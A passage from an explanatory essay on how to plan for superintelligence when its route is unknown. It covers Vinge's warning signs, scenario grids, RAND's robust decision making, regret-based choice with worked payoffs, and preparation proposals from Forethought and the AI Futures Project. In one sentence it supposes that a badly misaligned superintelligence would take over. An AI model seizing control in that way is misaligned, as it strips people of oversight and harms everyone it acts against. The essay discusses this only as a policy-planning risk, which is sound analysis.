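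Vinge called this speculation unusually wild, but it told people which sign of a coming singularity to watch for. Today's neural networks, which developers train instead of programming step by step, are close to the sign he described. How much this should change anyone's forecast depends on how likely the same sign was if no singularity was coming. Suppose, for illustration, that its probability was 80% if a singularity was coming and 30% if it wasn't. Someone who began at 50% should then move to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 73%. The 50%, 80% and 30% would have to come from somewhere other than Vinge's scenarios.

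## Choosing what to do when the route is unknown

People have to act even when they can't agree on how likely each route is. Before anyone knows how superintelligence will arrive, governments must decide whether to hire AI experts, fund safety research or negotiate treaties. They can make conditional forecasts of how each plan would turn out on each route, then choose one that does reasonably well on all of them, without first settling the probabilities of the routes.

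### A cell for every set of answers

In 1998 Mitchell Porter proposed a systematic way to list the possibilities. He suggested collecting every scenario for the singularity, including those in which it never happens, then finding the assumptions that distinguish them and turning each assumption into a question. Each question becomes one axis of a grid, so every cell is a different set of answers. An empty cell is a type of scenario that nobody has developed yet, and Porter thought these would give people something new to think about.

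Such a grid soon becomes too big to use. Ten questions with three answers each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cells, which would take one person almost thirty working years at an hour per cell. The grid can reveal neglected combinations of familiar answers, but not routes that depend on answers nobody listed.

Vinge replied that some scenario work benefits from focusing on three or four scenarios, with a few wildcards. But he found Porter's "spreadsheet" attractive for something like the singularity, and said a science-fiction writer would find stories in almost every cell.

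*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science, falls somewhere between the two. It starts from six uncertainties that seem both important and unresolved, and combines them into five narratives. Even two possible answers for each uncertainty would give 64 combinations, so most never become a narrative. The narratives leave out any intervention by the British government, so officials can add a policy to each one and see what changes. They also overlap, and the office expects the real future to include elements of all five, so it wouldn't make sense to give them probabilities that add up to 100%.

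### Vinge's signs, checked

Scenarios also help people decide what to watch for. In 1998, Vinge named two signs of a developing singularity besides the turn to biology-like methods of building software. The most effective research organisations would not have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers, and technological unemployment would be lasting, with jobs disappearing instead of moving to new industries.

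In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described the symptoms of a future without the singularity, which he called the Age of Failed Dreams. Programmers try to exploit more powerful computers and fail more and more spectacularly. Customers then stop wanting better hardware because nobody can use it properly, and manufacturers slow down even though they have not reached a physical limit. Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

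We can compare these signs with the state of AI in early 2026, which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They work at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and had language models draft most of the report under their direction.

| Sign | Would suggest | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biology-like methods produce the most powerful systems (1998) | Singularity | Yes, developers train neural networks |
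| Research isn't short of skilled labour (1998) | Singularity | Partly: AI tools make researchers more productive, but in early 2026 people still directed the research |
| Lasting technological unemployment (1998) | Singularity | AI's effects didn't show in economy-wide statistics in early 2026 |
| Software remains the province of software engineering (2007) | No singularity | Less and less: AI tools do part of the programming |
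| Demand for better hardware falls (2007) | No singularity | No, training one leading model costs $100 million to $1 billion, and investment is still growing |

The hardware sign is the clearest, since the opposite of what Vinge described has happened. The sign could still appear later if investors lose faith in AI. Unemployment is a poor warning sign because it comes late. Sarma and colleagues point out that governments need years to build up retraining programmes and unemployment insurance, so a government that waits for mass displacement will leave workers unprotected.

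Most of these signs help us judge whether a singularity is coming, but are little help in predicting who will own the first superintelligence or how many superintelligences there will be. A forecaster would need other signs for those questions.

People also disagree about how firmly to commit to a response. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a policy. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, and governments didn't change course dramatically after any of these. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends agreeing on signposts beforehand and revisiting plans whenever the world passes one. These positions are compatible, because officials can commit to reconsidering a plan at a signpost without committing to a particular decision.

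### Starting from the plan instead of the forecast

Around the turn of the millennium, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method called robust decision making. As explained by Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, analysts usually predict the future and then recommend the best plan for it. If people dispute the prediction, they argue about that instead of the plan. If they trust it and it turns out wrong, the plan may fail. Robust decision making starts with a plan and asks when it would fail:

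1. The decision makers list their goals, their options and the things they are uncertain about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, to see how the plan performs.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate failures from successes.
4. They look for changes that would prevent the failures, and the decision makers weigh up whether these are worth the trouble. Everyone then repeats the process until they settle on a plan.

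In 2005 a water agency in Southern California planned to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%, without allowing for climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 cases, counting it as a failure if costs were at least 20% above the best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of them. The main danger was a combination of at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.

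If the agency kept the same plan but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acted if it was, failures dropped to about 30. It chose to do this and also to recycle more water and store more in wet years, which brought failures down to 25. Most of the improvement came from being ready to change the plan, which didn't require better rainfall predictions. But water shortages develop over years, and checking every five years would be useless if superintelligence transformed the world within one year.

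The method also works when institutions are unpredictable. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that without it Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities, including how much a future Congress would pay. The guarantee saved taxpayers money over most of the range, and the agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation. Analysts didn't need to predict what Congress would do, because most of its possible choices led to the same advice.

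In both cases, RAND used a model to calculate the consequences of each set of assumptions. Nobody has a comparable model of the world after superintelligence, so a planner would have to rely on rough judgements about how each plan would turn out. The method doesn't require *P*(*r*), the probability of a route, but it still requires some idea of what happens on that route.

### Three routes and three plans

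Suppose there are three possible routes, A, B and C, and a planner has enough money for only one of three plans. The payoffs are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

| Plan | Route A | Route B | Route C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare only for A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Prepare only for B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Prepare generally | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

A plan's regret on a given route is how far its payoff falls short of the best available plan's. If the world takes route B, someone who prepared only for A gets 0 when she could have had 10, so her regret is 10. General preparation has a regret of 4 on A, 4 on B and 0 on C. A planner who wants to minimise her largest possible regret therefore prepares generally, and she doesn't need to know how likely each route is.

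Someone who does have probabilities might choose differently. Let *p* be the probability of A, and suppose B and C share the rest equally. Preparing only for A then has an expected payoff of 10*p*, and general preparation has

$$6p + 6\cdot\frac{1-p}{2} + 5\cdot\frac{1-p}{2} = 5.5 + 0.5p$$

Preparing only for A is better than general preparation once *p* passes 5.5/9.5, or about 0.58. Two planners who put A at 20% and 50% can therefore both choose general preparation, even though they disagree about how likely A is. If A has a probability of 95%, preparing only for it is worth 9.5 and general preparation about 6, yet a planner using the regret rule would still choose general preparation. The rule is useful when people have little idea of the probabilities, but it works badly when they have strong evidence.

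Another defect of the rule is that adding a bad plan can change its choice among the others. A reckless plan that pays 17 on route A and −10 on the other two has a largest regret of 20, so the rule never picks it. But adding it raises the best possible payoff on A to 17. The largest regret of general preparation then rises from 4 to 11, while that of preparing only for A stays at 10, so the rule now recommends preparing only for A.

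Planners can combine the two approaches. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over the uncertain numbers inside each climate-economic model but compares policies by regret across the models, because there is no strong consensus on how likely each model is to be right. A planner for superintelligence could likewise use probabilities within each route and compare policies by regret across routes.

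Unlisted routes may strengthen the case for general preparation. Suppose they have a combined probability of 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for the listed routes. Suppose also that general preparation has a payoff of 5 on unlisted routes and the other plans have a payoff of zero there. Preparing only for A is then better only if A has a probability of at least 0.56, or 93% of the listed routes' total. If general preparation also has a payoff of zero on unlisted routes, the threshold falls to 0.35, which is the same 58% of the listed total as before. So the case for general preparation depends heavily on whether it would help on routes that nobody has imagined.

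### Do the probabilities come back?

According to the EA Forum post *scenario planning for ai x risk*, a strategy is more likely to work in some scenarios than in all of them, so planners have to decide which scenarios are more probable.

A method that avoids stating probabilities may still assume some. Supporters of robust decision making tend to recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether this rule assumes probabilities. A planner who simply counts the futures in which each plan does well enough gets the same ranking as someone who gives every future an equal probability.

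The count then depends on how the planner divides up the future. In the three-route example, suppose a payoff of at least 8 is good enough. Preparing only for A succeeds on one route out of three, and so does preparing only for B. If the planner splits A into four variants, preparing only for A succeeds in four cases out of six, while preparing only for B succeeds in one. A now looks like the better choice, even though she has learned nothing new about the world.

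Whether a plan succeeds also depends on the payoff required. General preparation succeeds on all three routes if the required payoff is 5, and on none if it is 8. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance from the method's developers on how small a regret must be to count as small. They also ask why anyone should settle for a satisfactory plan rather than look for the best plan that takes robustness into account.

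These are good objections to judging a plan by the count alone. They matter less when the goal is to find a plan's weak points, since the water agency could learn which three conditions would ruin its plan without deciding how likely they were. Lempert and colleagues mostly present the method as a way to find such weaknesses and show people the trade-offs.

### Preparing for an intelligence explosion

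Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, is the most ambitious recent attempt to plan this way for superintelligence. They think AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people need to prepare for other problems as well as alignment. They reject the argument that this is unnecessary because a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over anyway, and an aligned one could solve the other problems. Some problems, they reply, will arrive before superintelligence can solve them. For example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control any superintelligence built there. Other problems need work early, while solutions are still available, because treaties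 take years to negotiate and the people in office when superintelligence arrives may have won their positions years before.

The United States and China could also agree now that whichever gets superintelligence first will share power with the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the winner would keep 80% and the loser would get 20%, and that each country values a share of power at its square root, so that the first 20% matters more than the last. A country with an even chance of winning can expect 0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 = 0.67 with the agreement, but only 0.5 without it. Once it has won, it would get √0.8, or 0.89, by keeping the agreement and 1 by breaking it. Both countries therefore have a reason to sign only while they don't know who will win, so this uncertainty helps them reach an agreement. They would still need a way to stop the winner from breaking it.

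MacAskill and Moorhouse favour measures that would help with many problems, including unforeseen ones. They want better AI tools for checking arguments and making forecasts, and they want civil servants to be allowed to use the best models. They also suggest agreeing on a trigger point for recognising that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Little would be lost if much of this proved unnecessary, and they compare it to home insurance, which people have to buy before a fire starts.

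This advice depends on the route. Forethought sees limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now because it will probably come late in the explosion. Putting off preparation would be a mistake if nanotechnology came before superintelligence, which Bostrom in 1998 considered possible. The trigger might also never occur if people reached superintelligence by enhancing human brains.

Sarma and colleagues recommend similar investments, such as government expertise in AI and the ability to test AI systems, because they would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or through a completely different method. But they note that fear of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution, while the downsides, such as research that nobody does, are hard to see. If the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations wouldn't be ready in time. In the three-route example,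 the value of general preparation on a fast route might then be close to 0 instead of 6.

A plan can also fail because nobody has thought through how it would work. In the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025), Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that anyone who recommends a policy test it by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone is following their incentives. For example, a government that plans to retrain workers replaced by AI would have to explain what happens if AI can do their new jobs too.

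The team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development in their next story, but the test led them to realise that neither country could easily check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. They revised the story to include an earlier crash programme to develop it, and gave this work a higher priority in their real policy advice.

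Turner and Kokotajlo think a policy needs at least a plausible story, but that having one doesn't show the policy is good. They see getting too attached to one scenario as the biggest risk, since people tend to overestimate the probability of events they can easily imagine. They recommend policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds. One reader objected that requiring a plausible story assumes too much rationality, because leaders sometimes act on ego or whim. Writers can include such a leader, but they then have to guess what that leader will do.

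### When even the sign is unknown

All these methods assume that planners can at least tell whether a plan would help or do harm on a given route. In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni raised what is probably the strongest objection to this assumption. If the evidence justifies only imprecise probabilities, which are ranges such as "between 40% and 60%" rather than single numbers, we may be unable to tell whether an action's long-run effect is good or bad on balance.

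Consider a treaty that delays superintelligence. It might give careful developers time to make it safe, which we can score as 10, or give reckless ones time to catch up, which we can score as −10. If *p* is the probability of the good result, the expected value of the treaty is

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

If *p* can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the treaty's value can be anywhere between −2 and 2. Adding a benefit of 1 moves that range to between −1 and 3, so the value could still be negative or positive. If we knew the treaty was worth exactly 0, any small extra benefit would make it worth signing.

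General preparation has the same problem. If A, B and C are equally likely and unlisted routes have a combined probability of 0.4, the listed routes contribute 0.6 × 17/3 = 3.4 to its expected payoff. If its payoff on an unlisted route could be anything from −20 to 20, its overall expected payoff is between −4.6 and 11.4. Preparation could plausibly do harm. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that merging AI projects might reduce dangerous competition but also make it easier for a few people to seize power.

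The objection doesn't favour doing nothing, because inaction has unknown long-run effects too. It implies that long-run effects may give us no reason to prefer either acting or doing nothing.

One reply is that people should settle on a single best guess, however rough. If that guess is *p* = 0.51, the treaty is worth 0.2 and they should sign it. But two sensible people with the same evidence might choose 0.51 and 0.49, and it seems wrong for the decision to depend on such an arbitrary difference.

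Others keep the range and use a rule to choose a plan. Mogensen and Thorstad mention two such rules, MaxMinEU and Liberal. MaxMinEU picks the plan whose lowest expected payoff across the range is highest. If A has a probability between 0.3 and 0.8 in the three-route example, preparing only for A could be worth as little as 3, while general preparation is worth at least 5.65, so MaxMinEU picks general preparation. Liberal allows any plan that is best for at least one probability in the range, so it allows both. But if the long-run effects of every plan could be enormously good or bad, MaxMinEU compares worst cases that are mostly guesswork, and Liberal may allow nearly every plan.

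A planner could also favour actions that keep options open and wait for better evidence. This is sensible if the people who hold those options later are wiser or better informed, but less so if they are reckless, and we don't know whether they will be.

The most practical reply to DiGiovanni's objection is that few decision makers try to count every consequence for all time. The water agency looked ahead to 2030, and it didn't need to know how its reservoirs would affect the year 10,000. A government that wants to protect its citizens over the next twenty years has far fewer effects to consider, and can often tell whether a measure would help. People who are preparing mainly for the sake of the very long-run future can't give this reply, so the objection remains serious for them.
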